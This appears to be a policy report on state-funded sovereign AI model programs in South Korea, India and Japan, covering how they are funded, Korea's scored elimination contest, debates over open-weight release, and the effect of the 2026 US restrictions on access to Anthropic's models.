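# Sovereign open-model programs in India, South Korea, Japan and other middle powers

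## What sovereign open-model programs are and why governments fund them

In a sovereign model program, a state pays or equips domestic organisations to build large AI models. South Korea, India and Japan each run one, and smaller efforts exist in countries from Indonesia to Switzerland. Governments mostly supply time on advanced computing chips, the resource private builders find hardest to get, and sometimes add data and cash. Companies, universities or consortia of both build the models, and many publish them for anyone to download.

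The programs are recent. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has helped model builders get computing power through its GENIAC scheme since February 2024. GENIAC is meant to establish domestic development capability quickly, according to METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026). India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) reported that South Korea chose its first five teams in August 2025, promised them a combined 200 billion won in support, and included digital sovereignty among its stated aims.

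### Models, weights and degrees of openness

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The same model may power a bank's chat window, a translation tool and a hospital's note-taking software. Jain and Thakur, who work in the office of the Indian government's Principal Scientific Adviser, argue for a policy on foundation models in particular because the developer's design and training choices, along with any biases, carry through to every product built on the model.

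A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers start with random numbers, have the model predict the next fragment of a text, measure the error and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce it. They repeat this across trillions of fragments. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it by training it further.

A model "trained from scratch" starts from random numbers. It is cheaper to download an existing model's weights and continue training them on, for example, Korean legal texts or Hindi conversations, but people disagree about whether the result is "sovereign". *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continued training for sovereign AI, argues that it is, because good open models come in many sizes, have nearly caught up with the best closed ones, and can close the remaining gap with further training. The paper concedes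 that a country that adapts a model has less control over its architecture. The country also inherits any biases or hidden backdoors in the weights, and the original developer usually keeps the training data and recipe secret, as Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East emphasizes. If American and Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, countries that rely on adaptation could only improve the last models they had downloaded, while a country with from-scratch experience could keep building new ones.

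A model's headline parameter count is a poor guide to how much computing power the program behind it can use. Many recent models, including India's Sarvam 105B, use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small routing component sends each fragment of text through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* lists Sarvam 105B at 106 billion parameters in total. The arithmetic needed for training (the training compute) depends on the active parameters, those that work on a given fragment. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per fragment of training text. So a model of 100 billion parameters that activates a tenth of them needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of a same-sized model that uses them all on the same text.

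An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. Ministries and companies often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most releases are not fully open because they leave out the training pipeline and the data. Switzerland's Apertus models are the standard example of fully open models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) says a fully open developer publishes its weights, data, code, recipes and values. It also acknowledges that fully open models are increasingly rare and less capable than open-weight ones. Outsiders can test how a model behaves with the weights alone, but they need the rest to check what went into it and, in principle, rebuild it.

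No developer can take back either kind of release. The weights are an ordinary file, and deleting the original does not remove copies that others have already downloaded. The developer also cannot see who runs the model or what they use it for. A company that serves its model over the internet can cut off an abusive customer or update the model for everyone overnight, but a publisher of weights can only post a corrected version and hope that people switch. Safety training gives limited protection, because a user can remove it with further training and share the altered copy. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest models takes so much hardware and skill that, at the frontier (the most capable models in existence at a given date), well-resourced actors account for most of this danger.

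Open models appeal to governments worried about dependence because nobody abroad can switch off a file on a ministry's own server. Openness also spreads the benefit of public money. India expects the models it funds to appear on a national platform, where startups and researchers can build on them. In 2025, South Korea's selectors gave high marks for open-source policies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. It is uncertain how capable a model governments would be willing to release openly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) raises the possibility that states will encourage open release up to some level of capability and hold back stronger models as national-security assets.

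### Which states count as middle powers

Scholars of international relations have used the term "middle power" for decades without agreeing on a definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has enough market, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how companies deploy models there. The paper identifies frontier developers using a threshold from Californian law, 10^26 operations of training compute. By the rule of thumb above, a model with 100 billion active parameters would have to train on about 170 trillion fragments of text to cross it. Published estimates put France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below the threshold, so the paper includes both countries as boundary cases.

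Others define middle powers by economic weight. The policy writer Anton Leicht uses the term for the "most advanced economies" outside the United States and China, a usage Schwab and colleagues set out to amend. This definition excludes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the Schwab sample. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists sixteen states and the European Union. The states range from Singapore, ranked third in a 2024 index of national AI capacity, to Vietnam, ranked 58th. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) focuses mainly on Europe, Japan and South Korea because of their capital, technology and markets.

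A list by wealth picks out states that could afford to build powerful models, while the Schwab test picks out states whose companies haven't yet built one. Under the Schwab test, a country leaves the group as soon as one of its companies does. Since this report is about who builds models, it makes sense to combine the two and define a middle power as a state other than the United States and China that has enough money, skill or market size to influence AI but no developer at the frontier.

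### The reasons governments give

Language and culture are recurring reasons for these programs. India has 22 officially scheduled languages, and Jain and Thakur warn that relying solely on foreign models would leave them under-represented. Japan's Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* calls it essential for the government's own AI system to use models fitted to Japanese vocabulary and cultural values. Values can include positions on territorial disputes. Asia News Network's *Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support* reports that a senior ruling-party politician asked DeepSeek, a Chinese model, whether the Senkaku Islands were Japanese and got the answer that they were inherently Chinese.

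Control over data depends on whose laws apply to it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel American companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Chatham House finds growing unease about this even among US allies, and the Canadian government warned in a November 2025 white paper that the country's data sovereignty was at risk. Hironobu Tanba, president of Noetra, the consortium that is to build Japan's national model, told Asia Times that dependence on overseas models could also send a company's confidential information abroad. India's national identity authority plans to run a custom system from the startup Sarvam AI on its own premises, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026).

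Neither reason alone requires a country to train a model from scratch. A ministry can download an open-weight model, tune it on local text and run it on its own servers.

Downloading a model is less likely to meet the goals of industrial policy, which aims to have engineers, suppliers and customers at home. In July 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi presented Japan's new national project as the first step towards "physical AI", meaning AI for robots and machinery. She expects 80 trillion yen of public and private investment in this field, including semiconductors, by fiscal year 2040 (METI, 2026). Japan's Digital Agency says it wants to use government purchasing to create steady demand for domestic models. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, talks of the country becoming one of the world's top three AI powers.

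The remaining reason is fear of losing access to foreign models. Until 2026 this was mostly a hypothetical.

### The restrictions of 2026

In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave only about fifty organisations access through Project Glasswing. Within weeks, according to ORF Middle East, the White House blocked a plan to expand the list to 120, and no non-US company had been publicly named as a member at that point. India's finance minister called an emergency meeting with the central bank and the national payments operator. A Singaporean minister told parliament that his government had no direct access to Mythos and that nobody should assume early access to every future model. The Asia Business Daily's *Baek Gung-hoon*, whose headline spells Bae's name differently, reports that Bae said in Seoul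 that Korea should stop asking whether it would join Glasswing and ask whether it could build a model of that class itself.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Mythos 5 was a restricted security tool, but Fable 5 was on general sale, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards and disputed that the finding was serious. The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) reported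 that Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency lost access to Mythos, which they had gained only earlier that month.

The controls lasted eighteen days, until the Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Foreign readers will have noticed that the department kept the option of reimposing the controls, and that OpenAI had limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

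People abroad cited the episode as a reason to build their own models. European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals in India for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, about 24 times the average yearly budget of the whole IndiaAI Mission. Ha Jung-woo, who took over as South Korea's AI policy chief in August, said that such export controls could return at any time and that the country must keep its own ability to make frontier models (*New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, The Korea Times, 2026).

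The restrictions strengthened the case for having a fallback more than the case for every country building its own model. All three large programs were already running by June 2026, so the restrictions cannot explain why they exist. Foreign users lost access to frontier models, which a weaker domestic model doesn't replace. Lim Jong-in, a security scholar at Korea University, told The Korea Times that displacing the leading global models through the national project would be extremely difficult. Some of the Indians in Stan's account wanted to adopt open-source and Chinese models, which nobody can switch off either. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends combining home-built models below the frontier with several overlapping contracts for the best foreign ones, and considers building at all costs a waste. A domestic model can also depend on American chips. Brookings points out that Noetra's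 planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves Japan's national model exposed to American jurisdiction.

At the same press conference, Ha himself wanted a review of whether the Korean project remained viable. Still, the ambition has shifted. In early 2026, Chatham House wrote that only the United States and China sought to dominate the frontier. A few months later, Bae said that Korea should also attempt models on a par with American and Chinese ones. He conceded in The Investor's *Bae Kyung-hoon says stronger investment in GPUs, data and talent is needed* that the builders' current computing power was far from enough.

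### The governance question, and the evidence for an answer

Large-scale dangers play little part in these debates. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a workshop held five days after the June order. It found that middle powers worry far more about dependence and market concentration than about cyberattacks, engineered diseases or AI systems that escape control. Yet the programs bear directly on those dangers. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to build, or not to release, models above some level of capability. If builders in a third country could reach that level and publish the weights, the limit would fail everywhere, including in the United States and China, because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, risks spread across borders irreversibly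 once weights are released. Limiting powerful AI would then be a many-player problem, in which a limit holds only if many separate builders or states keep to it. Whether it already is one depends on how close the middle powers are to that level, what they choose to publish, and which rules bind them.

Evidence on those points is uneven. Ministry announcements and press reports are good evidence of who received money and chips, and on what conditions, but weak evidence of whether the resulting models work. Licences and technical reports establish what a developer released, but the safety tests they report cover only what the developer chose to test, so they can't rule out other dangers. Benchmarks allow comparison across countries, but developers can tune models for them. Outsiders often have to estimate training compute from incomplete disclosures. Download counts are a poor measure of use,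 because one person may download a model ten times and never run it, while a company may download it once and serve millions of people. A survey of laws records legal duties but doesn't show whether they are enforced. Researchers can use strategic theory to work out what would follow if several states could build the same thing, but they need measurements to establish whether those states can.

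## South Korea: a state competition to choose national models

South Korea runs its national AI foundation model project as a knockout competition. The Ministry of Science and ICT lends computing chips to several teams, judges their models, drops the weakest team and gives the others more chips, until two remain. It launched the project in June 2025 and asked for a language model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry compares Korean models with foreign ones from the previous six months (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*), so the target rises whenever an American or Chinese developer releases a better model.

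### Five teams and what the state lends them

In August 2025 the ministry chose five consortia. Naver Cloud (part of the company behind Korea's biggest search portal), SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the startup Upstage each led one, with universities, chip designers and smaller AI firms as partners. The ministry did not select Kakao and KT, two of the country's best-known technology companies, which had also applied.

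In their bids, all five teams proposed to open their models to other companies for commercial use. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, later said the project was meant to grow the whole Korean AI industry by having participants release their results as open source.

The state's contribution is mostly in kind. Of the 200 billion won it promised in 2025 (roughly $150 million at the exchange rate of October 2026), about 10 billion was for datasets that the teams would share, including holdings of the National Archives, the statistics office and the patent office. Another 20 billion was for broadcast video. The government lent graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for training, to Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research. The other two of the five contestants, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, didn't need the loan because they had won a separate tender to supply the project's GPUs, The Korea Times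 reported.

The GPU loans have grown as the number of teams has fallen. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, puts them at around 768 Nvidia B200 processors for the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 for the second. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon has told parliament that the project supports each company with about 1,000 GPUs. Funding for specialist staff is much smaller. The ministry's 2027 budget proposal contains 25 billion won for a scheme to train or attract generative AI specialists. The teams also get the title "K-AI company", which they can show to customers.

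### How the judges divide a hundred points

Each round has 100 points: 40 for benchmarks (standard tests with known answers), 35 for outside experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions. The ministry has kept this split for both rounds so far but changed what the categories include.

In January 2026, the 40 benchmark points were split three ways. A government agency's own tests of mathematics, knowledge, long documents, reliability and safety were worth 10, and thirteen internationally known benchmarks were worth 20. The other 10 depended on how a team's model compared with a foreign model the team had named as its target. Ten experts from industry, universities and research institutes read the teams' technical reports and training logs. Forty-nine professional users, including heads of AI startups, tried the models on purpose-built websites and judged their usefulness and running costs.

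LG AI Research won easily, placing first or joint first in every part of the evaluation. Experts gave it 31.6 of 35 points, and users gave it all 25, compared with an average user score of 20.76. Its scores, as reported by Digital Today, add up to about 90 out of 100.

The comparison with a self-chosen target is somewhat suspect because a team that picks a weaker rival can beat it more easily. When reporters asked how close the Korean models were to those of global companies, Ryu said that some, including LG's, had reached at least 100 percent of their targets, but he conceded that a gap with the best models remained. By August the ministry had dropped this comparison from the test.

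### January 2026: Naver Cloud and borrowed weights

The ministry had planned to eliminate one team in January but eliminated two. It dropped NC AI for its low score. Naver Cloud scored among the top four, but the ministry eliminated it after ruling that its model was not independent.

The dispute concerned a small part of Naver's model, which handles video and sound as well as text. Such a model needs encoders, which turn pictures or audio into numbers that the language model can process. Naver disclosed in its technical report that its video and audio encoders used the weights of an existing open model. It kept those weights frozen, or unchanged, while it trained the rest of the system.

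The call for applications defined an independent model as one whose builder does everything in Korea from design to pre-training (the long first phase of training on general data), as opposed to a foreign model with further training on top. In explaining its decision, the ministry divided independence into three requirements:

- On the technical side, a team should design its own architecture, gather its own data and train the model from end to end. It may use open-source components, but it must reset their weights to random starting values and train them itself.
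- On the policy side, Korea must be able to go on developing the model at any time and to control its operation in any situation. Any open-source parts must come without licence terms that would let an outsider interfere.
- On the ethical side, a team must respect licences and say whose work it has drawn on.

The technical requirement decided the case. Ryu said that using outside encoders was common practice and that the ministry encouraged open source, but he objected that Naver had taken the weights as they were. He said a team should do its own training and not take a free ride on somebody else's training experience. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) prints the exchange in full.

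Naver replied that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed ones made up only a small share of the system. The ministry did not consider this reply because it had already closed the evaluation. Naver had not asked beforehand whether frozen encoders were allowed, and Ryu assumed it had relied on the published notice and the briefing for applicants. As *Digital Today* quotes it, the definition in the notice rules out fine-tuning a foreign model but does not settle whether a foreign component is allowed. Ryu more or less admitted the problem when he promised more specific standards for later rounds, including scores that depend on how much of the training a team did itself.

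Experts had also criticized two of the surviving teams, Upstage and SK Telecom, for how they had credited earlier work. The ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming but let both through, reasoning that they had designed their models and trained the weights themselves.

Whether the rule is sensible depends on why Korea wants independence. If the worry is that a foreign government or company might cut Korea off, a frozen encoder does little harm, since Naver already has the file. If the aim is for Korean engineers to know how to build every part of a modern system, the encoder matters more, because a team that has never trained one may not be able to replace it when better ones stop being free. The ministry's rule fits the second aim. It is also easy to check, because the training logs should show whether the weights started from random values. A rule about "control" would have been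 harder to apply to a file that anyone can download.

With two teams gone, the ministry reopened the competition for one more place, offering the added team the same total time, chips and data as the others. Eliminated teams could apply again with no penalty. Motif Technologies, a startup, won the place.

### August 2026: the highest benchmark score goes out

Four teams submitted models for the second round: LG AI Research with K-EXAONE 2.0, SK Telecom with A.X K2, Upstage with Solar Open2 and Motif with Motif 3. On 18 August the ministry announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage would advance.

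The ministry had rebuilt the benchmark part around the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score that an independent testing firm publishes for models worldwide. The index now counted for 25 points and the government agency's tests for 15. The ministry also added a panel of ordinary citizens. It selected 200 people at random within quotas for age and sex, and 185 took part. After complaints about the first round, it gave more weight to independence and practical usefulness.

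The ministry never published the teams' totals. Two days after the announcement it did release the winner and the average for each part, which 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, sets out:

| Part of the score | Maximum | Average of four teams | Best score | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 | Motif |
| Government agency's tests | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 | SK Telecom |
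| Outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 | LG AI Research |
| Professional users | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 | SK Telecom |
| Citizens' panel | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 | LG AI Research |

Motif did not advance despite having the best result on the index by a wide margin, while Upstage advanced without coming first in anything. Ryu said Motif had shown outstanding technology but did worse than the others on usability and applicability, which weighed heavily in the 75 points that did not come from the index.

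The published numbers allow a rough check of that explanation. The ministry reported that the first and last teams were 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 apart in the experts' scores and 5 apart in the users' scores. The four teams averaged about 17.6 points from users, and no team can have had more than 19.2, the sum of the two best panel scores. Those figures are consistent only if one team received about 14 points and the other three roughly 18 or 19. The experts' scores follow the same pattern, with one team at about 27 and three at about 29. Given what Ryu said, the team with the lowest user score was almost certainly Motif, and it may well have been last with the experts too.

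Motif's lead on the index couldn't make up for the marks it lost with users. *모티프 'Motif 3', 독파모 글로벌 평가 '1위'...업스테이지·SK텔레콤 2·3위* (서, 2026) reported index scores of 47 for Motif 3, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. The ministry seems to have converted these proportionally into marks out of 25, so ten index points were worth 2.5 marks. On that basis, Motif gained between 2.5 and 4 marks on its rivals from the index and lost between about 3.5 and 5 with users, not counting the experts' marks. The ministry's account of the result is therefore consistent with its own figures.

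It is unclear whether users were judging the right thing, since Ryu's praise for the winners was partly about the companies rather than their models. SK Telecom had large commercial deployments, and Upstage had a link to the internet portal Daum and a partnership with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) adds that SK Telecom had supplied an earlier model for defence use. LG AI Research earned credit for reliability and risk management, which are closer to properties of a model. A government that wants AI to spread through the economy has reason to reward a company that already has customers, but a contest scored this way may not pick the team best able to build a stronger model next year.

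Korean specialists disagree about the remedy. Several of those 서 (2026) consulted for *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* wanted less reliance on any single benchmark. Ahn Kwang-seob of Sejong University warned that teams can train for a familiar test and recommended using several that measure different skills. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would give an outside index at most 20 to 30 percent of the marks, arguing that with a larger share, the national budget would go towards optimising for a foreign leaderboard. The 25 percent used in August is within his limit. He was just as critical of the user panels, and wanted usability judged by measurements another tester could reproduce, such as response delay, running cost and how well a model works with other software. Park Seung-hee of the data company Nara Knowledge Information pointed out that a user's impression depends on the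 interface and tools as well as the model. That is a serious problem for the August result, because the user panels produced the widest gap.

Bae himself said in August that the evaluation system was lagging behind global standards. In July his ministry had promised the president a model ranked around tenth in the world before the end of the year (정, 2026, *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다*). In August the ministry put Motif 3 in tenth place on the index, the highest for any model from outside the United States and China, but removed its maker from the competition in the same announcement.

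Motif objected, and the ministry dismissed the objection in September. The company said it would keep building models for the world market. It lost the state's chips when it was eliminated, but it kept its staff, its methods and a model that scored higher on the index than any of the remaining teams' models. Naver Cloud is in a similar position. A count of the Korean organisations that can train a large model from scratch should therefore start with all the entrants that delivered one, not just the two that will be left at the end.

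### A second program, ten times larger

By the August decision, the ministry doubted that the competition could reach its goal. The best American models then scored between 61 and 63 on the index, and *Money Today* calculated that reaching 95 percent of their performance would have required a score above 57. Motif, the best of the four, scored ten points below that.

Ryu dates the rethink to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Between then and mid-June, the ministry asked companies and experts whether the existing project was enough. In the interview published as *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진* (이, 2026), he said they agreed that it was not. He also told reporters that giving each contestant a few more GPUs would not close the gap and that the companies themselves favoured pooling resources. The American order of 12 June that cut off foreign users came near the end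 of these consultations, so it may have strengthened the case for a larger program but did not start the review.

In July, Bae said Korean developers were each getting the equivalent of 500 to 735 GPUs. He said a model of the Mythos class would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin processors, at a hardware cost of around 3.5 trillion won. Lee (2026), in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*, reported that Bae was still trying to persuade the finance authorities.

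He largely succeeded. The budget proposal of 1 September set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 Vera Rubin-class processors and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens (fragments of text) of high-quality training data, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. With the 25 billion won for specialists, the total is the 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) the ministry now quotes for its "frontier AI" program, more than twenty times what the first five teams shared in 2025.

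The National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December. 김 (2026) reported the next day, in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*, that the budget kept the ministry's AI total at 9.4 trillion won, about 85 percent more than in 2026, including 4.6 trillion won for the chips, data and people needed to start on a top-tier model.

The funding also differs: the state lends chips and gives data in the first project, but in the frontier program it will buy a stake so that the public shares in any profits, and the companies must bring in matching private capital. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes one possible structure, a special purpose company set up jointly by several leading developers. Because this is an investment, the state-owned Korea Development Bank has to review the finances first. The ministry had not decided by October whether to admit foreign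 investors.

Political caution partly shaped this design. Bae told a parliamentary audit on 23 October that he had first meant to give the frontier work to the two finalists of the existing competition. He changed his mind because the new program would supply at least 10,000 GPUs, compared with about 1,000 per company under the old one, and people would accuse the government of favouring particular firms. This led to the open call and the equity stake. Park Jeong-ha, a People Power Party lawmaker, still had concerns. He put the private contribution at 11 trillion won of the venture's 16 trillion total, and asked whether the government would pressure companies to pay and then give the resulting venture a monopoly. He also complained that the ministry could not produce even a founding memo for a project of this size. Bae answered that some of the early meetings had no minutes. 서 (2026) recorded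 the exchange in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*.

The target has fallen although the budget has grown. In July Bae talked about a Mythos-class model. In October Ryu called it unrealistic to aim for parity with the American companies and their capital. He thought 5 trillion won from the state, with comparable private money, could produce a model close to the best Chinese open models. Success would make Korea frontier-adjacent, meaning behind the frontier but able to reach its present abilities within about a year or two. The ministry has dropped the 95 percent formula for this program and is working with experts on a more concrete goal.

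Like Japan's national model, the program would depend on Nvidia's chips, so American export controls on hardware could stop it.

### The timetable

The two programs overlap. The third round of the original competition runs until the end of January 2027, and the ministry expects to name two finalists in mid-February. Each finalist is to have 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027, as first promised, and can either join the frontier program or focus on adapting its models for particular industries.

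The ministry planned to open applications for the frontier program as soon as parliament passed the budget, choose the recipients in February at the earliest and begin work in March. Finalists do not get a place automatically, and companies that never entered the competition, including startups, may apply. The ministry was still deciding how much of an advantage, if any, to give the finalists. An industry specialist who had sat on the judging panel told ZDNet Korea that starting a new program before the old one had been judged was bound to confuse the companies.

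The government's explanations added to the confusion. In late September the Korean press reported that the ministry might abandon the final evaluation, which Bae denied on Facebook. At a briefing on 2 October, reporters repeatedly asked how the two programs fitted together and were told that the details were under discussion. That night the ministry clarified that the third evaluation would go ahead, support for the finalists would continue, and the frontier program was separate.

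### A security model for government

Korea is responding to Mythos without waiting for the frontier program. In July Bae announced a model specialised in finding software weaknesses, to be built by further training existing Korean models on security data and examples of vulnerabilities. He expected to start using it in the public sector before the end of 2026 and to decide around the same time whether private companies could use it. The 2027 budget proposal also included money for security-focused models and for automated defences against AI-driven attacks.

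The ministry doesn't let its contestants take this cheaper route, but the aim here is more modest. Bae claimed only that the result would find a wide range of vulnerabilities at the current level of technology, and he added that matching Mythos would take far more investment.

Within Korea's effort, the choice between open and closed release has the most immediate consequences for the security model. A tool that finds vulnerabilities in a ministry's software can also find them in other software, so publishing its weights would help attackers as well as defenders. Bae described deploying the model in government and then possibly in companies, but did not announce a public release.

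### Do the two tracks duplicate each other?

Lee Seong-yeob, who teaches technology management at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to use the frontier model once it exists and to ignore the weaker national ones. He argues that the government would then be continuing the first project mainly to keep a promise, and would do better to concentrate its resources. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University objects that the first project was itself supposed to produce a frontier model. He wants the ministry to say what the new one is for and how long it will take, and to avoid paying twice for things like datasets. Both professors gave their views in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, more harshly criticized the ministry's claim that the world had changed, writing that American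 and Chinese AI was already advancing when the project began and that Korea had lacked a strategy.

Bae replied that the tracks serve different needs. He wrote on Facebook that industry does not always need an enormous model. It needs AI suited to each field in cost, speed, security and specialisation, which the first project can supply. The frontier program is for cyber threats and unsolved scientific problems. He now says the first project aims to come closer to the open-weight models that people use worldwide.

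He is right that a factory or a call centre will often prefer a small, cheap model, but Korea doesn't necessarily have to train that model separately. A developer with a strong large model can use its output to train smaller ones, and a company can also adapt an open-weight model from abroad. A better reason to finish the first track is that its two finalists, with 1,000 GPUs each, will use a fraction of the computing power planned for the frontier program. Dropping them would also show every Korean company that the ministry keeps its promises for only about a year. Choi's question about purpose is harder to answer, because the goals of the two programs are not obviously different. Ryu wants the frontier program to produce a model near the best Chinese open ones, while Bae's revised goal for the older project is models closer to the open-weight ones used worldwide.

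Bae's argument also depends on the national models having customers. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, responded to the December budget by urging the government to become the first buyer. He wants public bodies to buy Korean AI services and mostly stop developing their own chatbots, so that startups can build the sales record that other clients ask to see.

### Whether the frontier model will be open

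The first competition rewarded teams for openness from the start. For the frontier program, the ministry has announced conditions on investment, matching funds and eligibility, but it has not announced a requirement to publish weights.

There are reasons to expect an open release. The program would build on technology and people from a project with open release among its aims, and Ryu measures success against Chinese open-weight models. Publishing the new model would also be the simplest way to let Korean companies build on it without asking permission.

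The reasons to expect a closed model seem stronger. Investors who put in trillions of won will want a return, as will a state that has promised to share the profits with the public, and selling access is harder when anyone can download the model. In an interview published in 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*, Ryu described the planned model as an asset for national security and strategy. Bae has compared frontier models to nuclear weapons and predicts that governments will tighten their control over them, and that China may follow the United States away from open release. The South Korean government may well come to apply the same reasoning to its own model.

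If so, Korea would have the split that *Beyond the Binary* anticipated. A closed Korean model would add one company, under one government, to the parties that have to agree on any limit on powerful AI, while an open model would add everyone with enough hardware to run the weights.

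## India: subsidised compute and equity for many builders

India's government has picked more model builders over time and holds no elimination rounds, unlike South Korea's ministry, which picks a few and then eliminates some in successive rounds. The government's IndiaAI Mission has a budget of Rs 10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or $1.2 billion) over five years. A division of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the mission, which has seven branches. One is for building foundation models, and the others include datasets, training courses, startup finance and a national computing service that provides the model builders with chips.

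### Renting chips from private companies

The chips in that service mostly belong to private data-centre companies. In August 2024 MeitY invited such companies to offer GPU time at fixed hourly prices. Nineteen bid and ten passed the technical evaluation, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. The lowest bid set the price for each type of chip, and other bidders could take part only by matching it. An hour on an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for training, cost Rs 170, compared with a market price of Rs 480, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). Customers who reserved the chip for six months paid Rs 139 an hour.

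The mission originally aimed to secure 10,000 GPUs. The first bidders offered more than 18,000, and a second round in May 2025 raised the total to about 34,000, as Analytics India Magazine reported. By February 2026 the total was 38,000 GPUs, plus 1,050 of Google's TPUs, a rival type of chip. Universities, small firms and government agencies also use the service, so only part of this capacity trains large models. Every chip on the January 2025 price list came from an American company (Nvidia, AMD, Intel or Amazon), so India's builders are as exposed to US export controls on hardware as Korea's and Japan's.

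On top of the low prices, the mission pays part of the customer's bill, though sources disagree on how much. MeitY announced a subsidy of up to 40 percent in January 2025. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* later reported that the state would pay the whole cost of training a foundation model and 40 percent for other uses. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026), a briefing from the government's press office, put the support at up to 25 percent of compute costs, through a mix of grants and equity. The sums published for the startup Sarvam AI, discussed below, fit the 100 percent figure best.

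### How the mission chooses builders

The call for proposals opened on 30 January 2025. Startups, researchers and companies could propose large or small language models, or multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text), as long as they trained them on Indian datasets. A panel from IndiaAI, the division that runs the mission, judged the team, technical approach, timetable, planned uses and finances. The panel accepted proposals until the 15th of each month and aimed to evaluate them within a month, first come, first served, according to IndiaAI's *Information webinar on call for proposals for India's foundation AI models*. It judged plans against a list of criteria, while the Korean judges compared finished models with each other. The criteria MeitY listed did not include releasing the weights.

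The mission had received 506 proposals by the end of April 2025, according to IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models*. Sarvam was the first winner, and Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI followed in May. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, set them a target of ranking among the world's top five. Eight more joined later that year, including a university consortium (BharatGen), a large IT company (Tech Mahindra) and specialists such as the video firm Avataar AI. Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* lists all eight.

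In a written reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in July 2026, Vaishnaw said the government had identified 20 proposals for support, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones. He also said the mission had supported 237 projects of all kinds and approved 9.318 million GPU hours. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) summarises the reply. Only five of the 20 models were public by then, according to Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*.

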